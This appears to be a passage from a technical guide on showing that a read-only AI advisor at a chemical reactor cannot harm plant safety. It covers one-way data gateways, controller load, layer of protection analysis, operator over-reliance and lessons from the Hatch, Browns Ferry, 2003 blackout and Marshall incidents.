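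PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA)* lists six guiding principles. One is that NOA must not jeopardise the stability, availability, security or reliability of the existing automation, and another allows less stringent requirements for the components that NOA adds. The second is acceptable only because of the first. Engineers can tolerate software that changes every month next to a reactor if its faults can't reach the existing automation, so they must demand from the boundary the quality they no longer demand from the AI.

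NE 177 covers that boundary. According to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, it defines three security zones: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on the premises, and monitoring and optimisation off the premises. The reactor's controllers and control-room screens belong in the first zone. Its AI belongs in the second if it runs on a server at the site and in the third if the supplier hosts it. A security gateway passes data out of the core, and NE 177 requires this flow to be one-way, "without any feedback". It also sets two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, which achieve different levels of security.

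"Without any feedback" describes what the gateway must do. The owner-operator still has to establish whether the product does this in hardware or software, and which profile it meets. A separate NAMUR recommendation, NE 178, covers requests that travel back towards the plant, and it becomes relevant once an AI can influence control.

CISA and its partner agencies prefer push designs to pull designs. In a pull design, the AI's server starts each transfer. It has an account on the historian and a permanently open route to it, so it can send a query at any time. Anyone who takes over the server gains the account and the route. In a push design, a computer on the plant side sends the readings on its own schedule, and no outside machine needs a login.

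Pushing data out also helps with the second premise, because the plant decides how much data leaves and how often. But a push over TCP still needs acknowledgements from outside, so a push design is not necessarily one-way. Following the agencies' advice removes the AI's standing access, but only a device that also blocks the replies can remove the return channel.

### What the nuclear rules add

US nuclear plants work under separate guidance for attacks and for faults. For attacks, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes a layered network in which data flows only outwards from the two most protected levels. The NRC accepts this approach, but a plant may use other methods that satisfy the regulations. The NRC issued a revised version of the guide in 2023, which it announced in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

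On faults, NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), also known as DI&C-ISG-04, covers communication between safety equipment and everything else. It accepts two-way communication, but only under restrictions that show how much work a return channel creates:

- The protection against outside influence must sit inside the safety equipment and keep working despite any malfunction, design error or software error outside it.
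- A separate processor must handle communication. It exchanges data with the safety processor through shared memory, and the safety processor has priority whenever both need access.
- The safety processor must not take part in handshaking or accept interrupts from outside. If it had to wait for a reply, a partner that went silent could stall it.
- It may use only messages of a predefined form. Each message carries every value, whether or not the value has changed, so the load is the same in a crisis as on a quiet night.

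NRC is especially strict about engineering workstations, the computers that engineers use to change a safety system's settings. Such a workstation must be restricted by unplugging a cable, or by a key switch that breaks the circuit physically or through hardwired logic. The disconnection must rely on hardware, like a diode, and not on software, like a firewall.

The restrictions guard against the many ways a message can go wrong. NRC gives a dozen examples, including messages that arrive late, repeat, overflow the receiver's memory or come from an unknown source. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Communications* (2024) adds masquerade, in which an ordinary message looks like a fail-safe one. With a two-way link, designers have to show that none of these faults can harm the safety function. If data can only flow out, no message from the AI's side can reach the safety equipment,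 so designers can skip most of that work. NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, an early draft, exempted systems with simple one-way communication to non-safety equipment from the rest of its communication section.

The 2009 document is no longer in force on its own because the NRC incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023, according to the agency's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*. A 2022 draft of the revised guide, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*, calls for enough independence to stop faults spreading from non-safety equipment and enough network capacity to prevent congestion. It leaves malicious attacks to the cyber security rules.

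None of this binds a chemical plant, but the division of labour is worth copying. The reactor's assurance case needs both a safety review and a security review. A safety engineer who asks whether a faulty server could stall the trip may never consider a stolen password, while a security specialist may secure every password without noticing that a legitimate data request slows a controller.

### Paths that a diode does not close

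A data diode blocks return traffic only on the cable where it is installed, so data may still reach the plant by other routes. Waterfall Security says an air-gapped network traditionally has no online connection to any outside system, whether by cable, Wi-Fi or optical fibre. Few plants that share data with an AI are this isolated, and people carry files even into air-gapped plants. Four other paths into the plant are each worth checking separately.

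- **Vendor remote access.** The company that supplied the reactor's control system may have its own modem or mobile-network router for support, installed years before the AI. CISA advises that any new remote connection should need approval and go through existing protective equipment: a buffer network between plant and office, or a jump host, a computer that all remote sessions must use. It also warns that some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a routine replacement part can bring a new path with it.
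- **Shared engineering workstations.** An engineer's laptop that loads controller code in the morning and displays the AI's recommendations on the office network in the afternoon connects the two sides, even if it never touches both at once. Malicious software can wait on the laptop in between.
- **Removable media.** Somebody has to bring updates to the plant-side proxy, often on a memory stick. A spreadsheet of recommended setpoints could arrive on the same stick and go into the control system through its import function, and then nobody would have typed the numbers or read them one by one.
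- **A second connection that nobody recorded.** A contractor may have run a temporary cable between two network switches while commissioning a pump. Tests of the diode will all pass, because they test the diode.

To find an unrecorded connection, engineers have to start from the equipment rather than the drawing. They trace each cable, survey for wireless signals, and check the devices each switch has detected against the inventory. Even then, they can report only that they found no other connection, which is weaker than proof that none exists. Confidence in the first premise should therefore be lower than confidence in the diode.

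A path back to the plant can also exist by design but be labelled as something else. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia went into an emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer had installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network, which staff used to monitor chemical and diagnostic data from one of the primary control systems.

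Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* quotes the Post's account, which draws on a report filed with the NRC. The update was supposed to synchronise data between the plant's control and business systems. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems interpreted the missing data as a fall in the water reservoirs that cool the fuel. An IEEE Spectrum article, reproduced in Media Monarchy's *software update brings down nuclear power plant* (2008), reports that the company then physically removed the connections between the two systems.

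The computer was used for monitoring, but it synchronised two sets of data, so either side could change the other. A reviewer who considered only the computer's purpose could have passed it as read-only. A diode would have blocked the reset. A firewall rule against writes would also have blocked it, but only if someone had recognised that the rule was needed.

Hatch also shows how equipment can misread missing data. An NRC research report on safety-system communications distinguishes information failures, in which a message seems valid but is wrong, from communication failures, in which a message is lost. At Hatch, a communication failure seems to have led to an information failure, because the safety systems treated missing data as a low reading. The error was in the safe direction, and the plant lost two days of production. If the missing data had looked like a normal water level, the same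 reset could have hidden a real shortage.

### How reading can disturb a plant

A perfect data diode has no effect on what happens on the plant side, where every reading has to come from a device that also performs other functions.

Network traffic can disable equipment without anyone sending a command, as happened at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps on Unit 3 stopped. These pumps drive water through the reactor core, and losing them at high power can make the core unstable, so the operators shut the reactor down manually, as their procedures required. They found that the controllers of the pumps' variable-speed drives had stopped responding. The controller of a water-treatment unit on the same plant network had failed at the same time.

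According to the NRC, the plant's owner found that the root cause was excessive network traffic, which made the drive controllers malfunction. Site staff tested the controllers and confirmed that heavy traffic made them fail, at levels the existing 10-megabit network could reach. The owner disconnected the controllers from the network before restarting the unit, and its corrective measures included firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them.

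The source of the traffic remains unsettled. The Register (2007) reported that the water-treatment controller appeared to have flooded the network. The NRC notice leaves this open but cites information from the controller's vendor that the controller's failure was more likely a symptom than the cause. Control Global's *Network Design and Testing* (2007) suggested a faulty device or a network scan by IT staff among the possible causes. An outside attack is the least likely explanation because the control network was physically and electrically independent of networks that reached outside the plant, according to a letter from NRC (2007). The letter also states that all the safety systems worked as designed.

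Browns Ferry shows that traffic alone can cause equipment to fail on a network with no route to the outside, though it is not a case of data collection stopping a reactor. A diode at the edge would have made no difference. The NRC notice lists incompatible additions and unplanned expansion among the major contributors to such failures. An AI project often involves both, since it adds collectors and sensors inside the boundary to get more data.

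Every device on a basic network must spend time reading each broadcast packet, even one meant for another device. A 10-megabit network can carry nearly 15,000 of the smallest packets a second. At that rate, a controller that takes 70 microseconds to read and discard each packet would need slightly more than a second of processing for every second of traffic, leaving no time to control its pump.

Ordinary data requests can overload a controller in the same way. Suppose the reactor's temperature controller needs 60 milliseconds to process each control cycle and 2 milliseconds to answer each request for a reading, and gives requests the same priority as control. If it receives *r* requests a second, each cycle takes 60 / (1 − 0.002*r*) milliseconds.

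| Requests per second | Time for one control cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 milliseconds |
| 200 | 100 milliseconds |
| 400 | 300 milliseconds |
| 490 | 3 seconds |
| 500 | The cycle never finishes |

A cycle of 300 milliseconds is fast enough to control a temperature that changes over minutes, so the first 400 requests do no visible harm, but the next 100 stop the controller. An owner-operator that found no problem at 200 requests would have learned little about what happens at 490, so the test has to cover the heaviest collection and some margin beyond it.

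Taking data from the historian avoids most of this load. The historian already collects its readings for other purposes, so another reader adds no load on the controllers. The load does increase if the AI's developers ask for a measurement that the historian does not yet collect, or for an existing one ten times as often. Either request looks like a small database change to the person submitting it, even though it makes the historian take more data from the controllers.

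The timing of the load matters too. Many historians save capacity by recording a value only when it changes. Few values change in steady running, but nearly all of them change when the reactor is upset, so traffic peaks just as the controllers are busiest. Traffic also peaks after an interruption, when the collector fetches everything it missed.

Shared hardware creates a different kind of dependence. Many sensors report a temperature as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the reactor's sensor covers 0 to 160 °C, 80 °C is 12 milliamps. To give the AI the same reading, an engineer might wire a second instrument into the circuit. If that instrument's wiring breaks, the current falls to zero and the controller loses its measurement too. Because a real reading never falls below 4 milliamps, a well-configured controller will treat the zero as a fault and not as extreme cold, which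 is the check that would have helped at Hatch.

Plant operation and monitoring can share a sensor safely. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, describes one-way methods, including analogue interfaces, for isolating plant operation from monitoring and diagnostics while letting both use the same sensors. At the reactor, an isolator could do this by copying the sensor's current signal to the second instrument without joining the two circuits.

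### Non-interference inside one computer

Sharing is hardest to assess when data collection and the safety function run on the same processor. If a computer runs both safety and non-safety software, IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, requires engineers to treat all of it as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures of the non-safety software cannot adversely affect the safety functions.

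To use that exception, they have to show that the programs do not interfere with each other in memory or in time. This means that the non-safety program cannot alter data the safety program uses, and cannot make the safety program act late by taking too much processing time or holding a shared resource for too long.

Suppose the logic solver for the reactor's trip has an optional feature that exports diagnostic data, and the AI's developers want that data. The trip has five seconds to stop the feed. If the sensor and logic take half a second and the valve takes four, only half a second is left. An export task that occupied the processor for one second at the wrong moment would make the trip late, even if every exported reading was correct and no data entered the plant. Unless the supplier can prove that the export task cannot interfere with the trip, the owner-operator should leave the feature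 off. The historian can collect the same temperature from the control system's own sensor.

IEC 61508-3 applies to safety-related software, so it does not govern the ordinary temperature controller. But the same two questions, about memory and time, are still the right ones for any computer that runs both plant software and a data collector.

### Tests for the example reactor

The owner-operator can use calculations like these to decide what to measure, and the measurements are the evidence. CISA advises testing an AI system for safety effects such as delay, as with any new OT system, and testing it on test equipment before the live plant where possible. Some of the tests below can do damage. An attempted write that succeeds will change a real setpoint, and a network scan can produce the kind of traffic that stops a controller. The owner-operator should run the inward tests with the feed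 shut off and the overload test on a spare controller.

| Test | What the engineers do | Result that supports the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Connection survey | Trace every cable, survey for wireless signals, and compare the devices on each switch with the inventory | Every connection has a recorded purpose and an owner |
| Diode direction | Connect a light meter to the plant end of the fibre, with the business-side proxy running | No light arrives from the business side |
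| Inward traffic | From the AI's server, and then from the business-side proxy, try every port and attempt to write a setpoint of 78 °C | A recorder on the plant side captures nothing, and the setpoint stays at 80 °C |
| Account rights | Log in to the historian with the plant-side proxy's account and attempt to change a test value | The historian refuses the change |
| Peak load | Compare controller cycle times and network traffic with collection off, in normal use, and during a simulated upset with a backlog to fetch | Cycle times stay within the design limit, and traffic stays below a set ceiling, such as the 80% in CISA's example |
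| Overload | Increase the requests to a spare controller until it slows or stops | The failure point is well above the peak load |
| Disconnection | Unplug the data feed without warning, leave it off for an hour, and reconnect it | The controllers and alarms behave as before, and the AI's screen marks its data as out of date |
| Restart and update | Restart each proxy and the AI's server, and install an update on each | No value changes on the plant side |
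| Trip timing | Simulate a reading above 100 °C while data collection is at its peak | The feed stops within five seconds |

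## Showing that plant safety does not rest on the AI

The reactor could pass all these tests and still depend on the AI for its safety. A diode keeps the AI's output from reaching the valves, but an operator may still stop watching the temperature because the AI monitors it. The third premise, that plant safety does not rest on the AI, needs evidence about how the safeguards would perform if the AI were absent or wrong.

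Safety credit is the risk reduction that a plant's safety analysis attributes to a safeguard. An alarm that fails one time in ten lets through a tenth of the events it should stop, so its credit is a factor of ten. The reactor's AI has no safety credit, and an analysis written before the owner-operator installed the AI will not mention it. The AI can still make that analysis wrong in two ways. A safeguard that has credit may come to depend on the AI and fail when the AI fails, or the AI's advice may create demands on the safeguards beyond those the analysis counted.

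### How layer of protection analysis works

Engineers often work out these credits using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They choose an initiating event that could lead to an accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand. The result is the expected frequency of the accident, which they compare with a target. They repeat this for every other initiating event.

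For the reactor, let the initiating event be a loss of cooling and the accident a ruptured vessel. The figures are illustrative. Cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The alarm with the operator's response fails 0.1 of the time, the trip 0.01 and the relief valve 0.01:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year, or one in a million years.

Nobody could confirm such a figure by watching the plant. Like the storage-tank figure, it holds only if the layers fail independently. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a talk by a specialist at the British regulator's laboratory, gives three rules for crediting a layer. The layer must be independent of the other layers and of the initiating event, effective enough to prevent the unsafe state without help from any other measure, and auditable, with documents that demonstrate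 its independence and effectiveness.

A protection layer must be independent of the initiating event, so the same alarm can count as a layer for one event but not for another. If the reactor's 90 °C alarm shared the control loop's sensor, it would still count when a cooling pump fails, but not when that sensor sticks.

People are harder to fit into the method than equipment. Chambers helped assess the analyses that British fuel depots submitted after the 2005 Buncefield explosion. In his examples, the operator who calculates the room left in a tank and monitors the filling also checks the levels and responds to the alarms, so the same person controls the process and protects against errors in controlling it.

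He lists three situations in which HSE would refuse credit for an operator's response: the operator acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. The first would arise at the reactor if the operator cut the feed by closing the trip's shut-off valve, because both layers would fail if that valve stuck open.

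Chambers also warns that LOPA works poorly for complex systems and that wrong assumptions about operators are a significant source of error. The reactor's figures are therefore more useful for comparing cases than for predicting accidents.

### When a safeguard comes to depend on the AI

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats a credited alarm as a chain: a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment through which the operator acts. It allows a risk reduction factor of up to ten for a low-integrity alarm function. Above that, the whole chain counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet a stricter standard. The reactor's alarm, which fails one time in ten, is at the limit of the low-integrity class. Even in this class, HSE expects more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than for an ordinary alarm.

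Suppose the operators find the AI's one-line summaries easier to read than the control room's alarm list, and after some months they respond to an alarm only when the AI mentions it. Their response now depends on the AI, although the plant's wiring is unchanged. While the AI is out of action, they would not respond to the alarm if the cooling failed. The alarm's probability of failure therefore rises from 0.1 to 1, and the accident frequency rises tenfold to 0.00001 a year.

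The effect of AI failures on the average accident frequency depends on how quickly staff notice them. If the AI fails twice a year and staff notice each failure within an hour, the average hardly changes. If each failure goes unnoticed for a month, the alarm layer is missing for two months of the year, and the average is 2.5 times the original.

This assumes that the AI and the cooling fail at unrelated times. If they share a power supply, one power cut can stop both the cooling pump and the AI's server, so the alarm layer is missing when the reactor loses cooling. If half of all cooling failures began that way, the average would be 5.5 times the original, even if the AI never failed at any other time.

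Chambers sums up a complete layer as "detect – think – do", and notes that claims for operators often cover only detection. Dependence on the AI can develop at any of the three stages. An operator may hear the 90 °C alarm from a horn and sensor that are independent of the AI, and then ask the language model what the alarm means. If it replies that the rise is a normal effect of the new feed rate, the operator may wait. The layer has then failed because the operator relied on the AI at the "think" stage, even though all the equipment in the layer worked.

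The AI can also weaken an operator's response to an alarm without taking part in it. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper on the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' website, lists the operator's training and time to respond among the factors that determine an alarm's probability of failure. An operator who has stopped following the temperature, or who has not cut the feed by hand for two years, is likely to respond more slowly. Either problem could raise the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.2, which would double the accident frequency.

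### When advice creates new demands

A hazardous recommendation can look normal. On a hot day, when the cooling water is warmer than usual, the AI might recommend a feed rate that would be safe in spring but now makes the reaction give off more heat than the jacket can remove. If the operator enters it, the temperature climbs towards 100 °C.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year, about three a day, and one in 1,000 is hazardous. If operators accept half of the hazardous ones, that adds 0.5 demands a year. The acceptance rate of one half is a placeholder, and the owner-operator would have to measure the actual rate.

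The alarm gets no credit against these demands. The operator became part of the initiating event by accepting the advice, so under the independence rule they cannot also be the safeguard against it. The practical reason is that the misled operator expected the new settings to change the temperature and may take a rising reading as confirmation that they are working. Only the trip and the relief valve remain, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 accidents a year.

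| Case | Demands a year | Alarm fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Cooling fails while the alarm depends on an AI that is down | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Operator accepts hazardous advice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

The advice adds fifty times the original accident frequency, even though the AI has remained read-only and has given sound advice 999 times out of 1,000.

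An owner-operator can also work backwards from the risk it is willing to add. If the AI may add no more than the original 0.000001 a year, operators may accept hazardous advice at most 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years. At 1,000 recommendations a year, that is 1 in every 100,000 recommendations. If operators still accepted half of the hazardous advice, at most 1 in 50,000 recommendations could be hazardous. If 1 in 1,000 were still hazardous, the operators, or a limit built into the control system, would have to stop 99 of every 100 hazardous recommendations.

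Operating experience cannot confirm a rate that low. Even with no hazardous acceptances, operators would need about 300 years of records to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100 years. But records can reveal a rate that is much too high. In the example, demands on the trip rise from one in 100 years to about one every two years, so a second trip within a few years of installing the AI should prompt an investigation.

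### The assumptions behind the factor of fifty

The factor of fifty comes from dividing the 0.5 new demands a year, which nothing stops before they reach the trip and the relief valve, by the 0.01 a year that already got past the alarm. The reliability of the trip and the relief valve does not affect it, because both appear in the original figure and in the added one. If the operator did recover from their own mistake nine times in ten, the alarm would regain its credit and the advice would add five times the original frequency instead of fifty. That is still too much for an owner-operator that wants the advice to add no more than the original frequency.

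It matters more that the trip and the relief valve work as well against bad advice as they do against a loss of cooling. This requires them to be independent of the AI, so neither their settings nor their test dates may be based on its recommendations or forecasts. If the planner doubles the interval between relief valve tests on the AI's advice, the valve's probability of failing on demand roughly doubles from 0.01, and so does the accident frequency in every row of the table.

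They must also be able to handle the event. Engineers size a relief valve for particular emergencies, and in this reactor the largest might be a loss of cooling at 10 tonnes of feed an hour. If the operator has accepted 14 tonnes an hour, the valve may open on time and still be too small. Without credit for the valve, the accident frequency from bad advice is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005 a year (once in 200 years), which is 5,000 times the original figure.

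The trip has a similar limit. It closes the feed valve, but this makes the reaction die down only if little unreacted feed is already in the vessel. The AI tends to recommend more feed at a lower temperature, which can leave more of the feed unreacted. If the reactor later warms up, that feed can go on reacting after the valve has closed. The owner-operator therefore has to ask the process engineers which combinations of feed and temperature the two safeguards were designed for, and treat any other combination as a new case.

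### When silence looks like good news

When an AI fails obviously, with a blank screen or an absurd recommendation, the operator knows to look elsewhere. In a silent failure, the AI stops detecting trouble but nothing on the screen changes, so people take the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well.

While the AI works, operators are right to be reassured when it gives no warning. Suppose the chance that the cooling is deteriorating on a given day is 1 in 1,000, and a working AI would detect it nine times out of ten. A day without a warning then reduces the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If the AI has stopped working, the lack of a warning carries no information and the chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the operator still behaves as if it were 1 in 10,000.

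An AI can fail while its server is still running. Markussen and colleagues point out that it may raise no alarm in a situation it was not trained for. Safeguards that depend on human action will then work only if somebody realises from other information that something is wrong. Process readings do not always help, because faulty data can mislead both the AI and the operator, and small deviations are hard to spot by eye. Markussen and colleagues consider insight into the process more important, in most cases, for noticing a problem than insight into how the AI works.

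They conclude that a barrier against software errors needs a means of detection completely independent of the software. Their example is a safety function that acts automatically when its own measurement passes a fixed limit. The reactor's trip fits that description, but the operator's response to the alarm does so only if the operator does not wait for the AI.

### Failed alarm software in the blackout of August 2003

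The best-documented case of silent failure involves ordinary alarm software, not AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it began in Ohio, in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

| Time | What happened | What the operators knew |
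|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and soon afterwards the alarm software stalled | Nothing on their screens reported the failure |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected | A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32, and the operator, who had no alarm for the event, dismissed the report |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server running the alarm software failed, then its backup | Automatic pages went to the computer support staff, who did not tell the control room |
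| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees | No alarm sounded |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server, but the alarm software stayed frozen | Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were working |
| 15:42 | An operator told the support staff about the alarm problem | 88 minutes had passed since the last valid alarm |
| About 16:06 | The failures began to cascade across the region | |

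The alarm software had stalled, but the rest of the system generally went on collecting valid measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly and with difficulty. They did not know because the system had no alarm to warn them of this failure. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

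Two ordinary precautions failed in ways that an AI project could easily repeat. The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state, so it had the same fault. A second copy of the reactor's AI would likewise have the same blind spots as the first. The diagnostics after the restart correctly showed that every program was running, but the alarm program was doing nothing useful. Similarly, a status light that shows the AI's server is on would not show whether the AI is working properly.

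The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a further, outside check with its software, which estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to switch it on again and went to lunch. That error and an out-of-date line status kept the tool effectively out of service until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

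NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of people and organisations, and expressly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Trees had outgrown their clearances over several years, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. The case is better evidence for the narrower point that a loss of alarms can go unnoticed. Trained operators worked for well over an hour without realising that their alarms had stopped, even while people outside were phoning them with contradictory information.

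### What evidence supports the premise

Adelard says that a claim of independence for an AI needs a "very careful demonstration". At the reactor, this starts with a hazard analysis that removes the AI, to find safeguards that have come to depend on it. For each initiating event, the analysts check whether any credited safeguard uses the AI to detect a problem, decide on a response or carry it out. If one does, they set that safeguard's probability of failure to 1 and check whether the accident frequency still meets the target. They then put the AI back into the analysis as a source of hazards, adding a row for each kind of hazardous advice they can identify, to find the extra demands it places on the safeguards.

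An analysis done in a meeting room will miss habits that nobody has written down. Chambers warns that desk-based studies often lack information on how operators actually work, and says HSE is keen to see a task analysis, which is a step-by-step study of what the person does. At the reactor, the analysts should sit through a night shift and watch which screen the operator looks at first when an alarm sounds.

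The owner-operator should also run a drill with the AI switched off. The drill has to last at least a full shift, so that operators face the routine decisions they now make with the AI's help. The disconnection test described earlier lasts an hour and mainly tests equipment. During the drill, trainers simulate 90 °C alarms and record whether the operator cuts the feed or increases the cooling in time. If crews respond correctly to 29 simulated alarms in a row, the owner-operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate under drill conditions is below 0.1. The rate may be higher for real alarms, when no trainer is in the room.

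One drill soon after installation would prove little, because the operators would still have their old habits. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment safely without it, and that they may miss safety information the AI has missed. Both effects take time to develop, so the owner-operator should repeat the drill, say once a year, and compare the response times. Steadily rising response times would be a defeater for the premise even if every crew still passed.

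Finally, the credited alarm must reach the operator by a route that does not depend on the AI. At the reactor, this means a separate sensor wired to a horn and a light in the control room, with no historian, business network or AI in between. Engineers can test this by switching off the AI's server and the historian and simulating 90 °C at the sensor. The route must also carry the right information. A few of FirstEnergy's charts did not depend on the failed computers and worked all afternoon, but they mostly showed the grid's frequency, from which the operators could learn little about the lines they were losing.

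A regular test of the AI's warnings guards against silent failure. Once a shift, a program could feed the AI a made-up record of deteriorating cooling, kept separate from the live data, and check that the expected warning appears. If it does not, the screen should show that monitoring has stopped. The test checks that the AI still detects a known problem, which FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics did not establish for its alarms. It does not show that the AI would detect an unfamiliar problem.

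### Whether an AI that nobody relies on has any value

An owner-operator might object that there seems to be no reason to buy the AI if the plant must be as safe without it as with it, and nobody may rely on its warnings.

The premise rules out only reliance that would make the plant less safe when the AI fails. The reactor's owner-operator can still rely on the AI for higher output and lower energy use. If the AI fails, the plant returns to its old settings and earns less that day.

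An AI can improve safety even if the safety analysis takes no credit for it. Adelard says a potential benefit of AI is detecting faults earlier, which puts less stress on the protection systems. It also says that if the AI is added to existing measures, its failure may be safe. Suppose the reactor's AI spots half of all cooling failures early enough for the operator to prevent a demand on the protection systems. The accident frequency falls from 0.000001 to 0.0000005 a year. The safety analysis still records the higher figure, and if the AI stops working, the plant returns to a level of risk the owner-operator had already justified.

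The objection is stronger when applied to people. Operators who use a warning every day cannot easily stay as watchful as they would be without it, and telling them not to rely on the AI will not change that. The drills therefore matter more than the wording of the procedures.

In the example, halving the cooling failures that reach the alarm prevents 0.0000005 accidents a year, but the hazardous advice adds 0.00005, a hundred times as many. Even an AI that caught every cooling failure could prevent no more than the original 0.000001 accidents a year, and one accepted hazardous recommendation in 100 years would cancel that benefit. An owner-operator that wants the AI mainly for safety would do better to install the early warnings without the recommended settings.

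## Showing that wrong advice is caught before someone acts on it

An owner-operator that keeps the recommended settings needs the fourth premise, that the operator or a limit in the control system catches wrong advice before it does harm. To support this premise, the owner-operator has to measure how often operators at its own plant accept hazardous advice, instead of relying on the assumption that they accept half of it.

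### Four conditions for an independent check

A check on the AI's advice is independent only if it can reach a different answer. The person checking needs information that does not come from the AI, enough time to use it, the competence to interpret it, and real freedom to refuse the advice. If any of these is missing, the person's approval adds no protection.

Suppose the operator raises the feed to 11 tonnes an hour on the AI's advice, and an hour later the 90 °C alarm sounds because a cooling-water pump is failing. The temperature will reach 100 °C in ten minutes. The operator asks the language model for the cause, and it wrongly answers that the extra feed has warmed the reactor and the temperature will soon settle.

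The operator can check the AI's advice against the control-room screens. Suppose the cooling water normally warms by 10 degrees in the jacket. A tenth more feed gives off about a tenth more heat, so at the same flow the water should now warm by about 11 degrees. If it is warming by 20, the extra feed cannot explain it, and the flow has probably halved. The check would not be independent if the operator took the readings from the AI's own trend page. It would also not be independent if the AI and the control-room screens shared a faulty sensor, because the wrong reading would then seem to confirm the wrong advice.

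Time is tighter. The reactor keeps warming for about three minutes after the feed stops, so the operator must cut the feed by the seventh minute. Noticing the alarm takes one minute, asking the AI and reading its answer takes another, comparing the readings takes three, and cutting the feed takes one. That leaves one minute to spare, which a phone call or a second alarm would use up. Advice to wait is especially dangerous because following it takes away the time needed to check it. If the operator waits five minutes for the temperature to settle before comparing the readings, they will cut the feed in the eleventh minute, when the trip should already have acted.

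The operator also has to know what a 20-degree rise in the cooling water means. Adelard says that to take ownership of an AI's output, operators must in a sense be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. It also observes that a plant may install AI to increase throughput or to employ less skilled and less costly operators. Higher throughput leaves operators less time to check the AI's advice, and less skilled operators are less able to check it.

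Operators' freedom to refuse the AI's advice depends on more than the written procedure. If they must justify refusals in writing but not acceptances, or must phone the production manager before cutting the feed, accepting the advice is always easier. The phone call alone could use up the spare minute. A log with no refusals could mean that the AI is always right or that nobody feels able to say it is wrong.

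The same operator may meet all four conditions on a quiet morning, with an hour to think and an engineer nearby, but fail two of them during an alarm at night. An assurance case therefore has to make the claim separately for each situation in which the AI gives advice.

### The leak alarms at Marshall

Ample time and good information do not guarantee that people will use them. On 25 July 2010, an Enbridge crude-oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*, in 2012. The pipeline had leak-detection software that compared the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line and raised an alarm when they did not match. The software controlled nothing, so stopping a pump or closing a valve was up to the control centre's staff.

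The pipe broke during a planned shutdown, and the software raised alarms. The staff attributed the alarms to column separation, in which low pressure lets a pocket of vapour form in the line and upsets the software's calculation. They then restarted the line twice. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when a gas company employee phoned them. About 840,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts.

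According to the NTSB, the staff had reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure, but gave more weight to an analyst's mistaken interpretation of the alarms. A rule required them to shut down the line if its state remained uncertain for ten minutes, but the control centre had come to accept departures from the rule. The NTSB also blamed inadequate training. Of the four conditions, the staff therefore had ample information and time, and the rule required them to refuse to pump.

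Under this kind of rule, staff must shut down unless they can explain what they are seeing, and a plausible explanation seems to be enough. At Marshall, a human analyst supplied one. This weakness matters more with a language model, because the reactor's AI can produce a plausible explanation for any alarm in seconds. A safer rule would depend on a reading, for example by requiring staff to cut the feed unless the cooling water flow reads normal.

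At Marshall, the software's alarms were correct and the people who interpreted them were wrong, so it is not a case of people obeying a machine that was wrong. It shows that people can trust a confident interpretation over direct evidence even when they are not short of time.

### Experiments in which AI advice helped

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow an automated instruction that is wrong. In a plant, operators risk an omission error if they stop watching the temperature because the AI has not flagged a problem, and they make a commission error if they enter a hazardous setpoint that the AI recommended.

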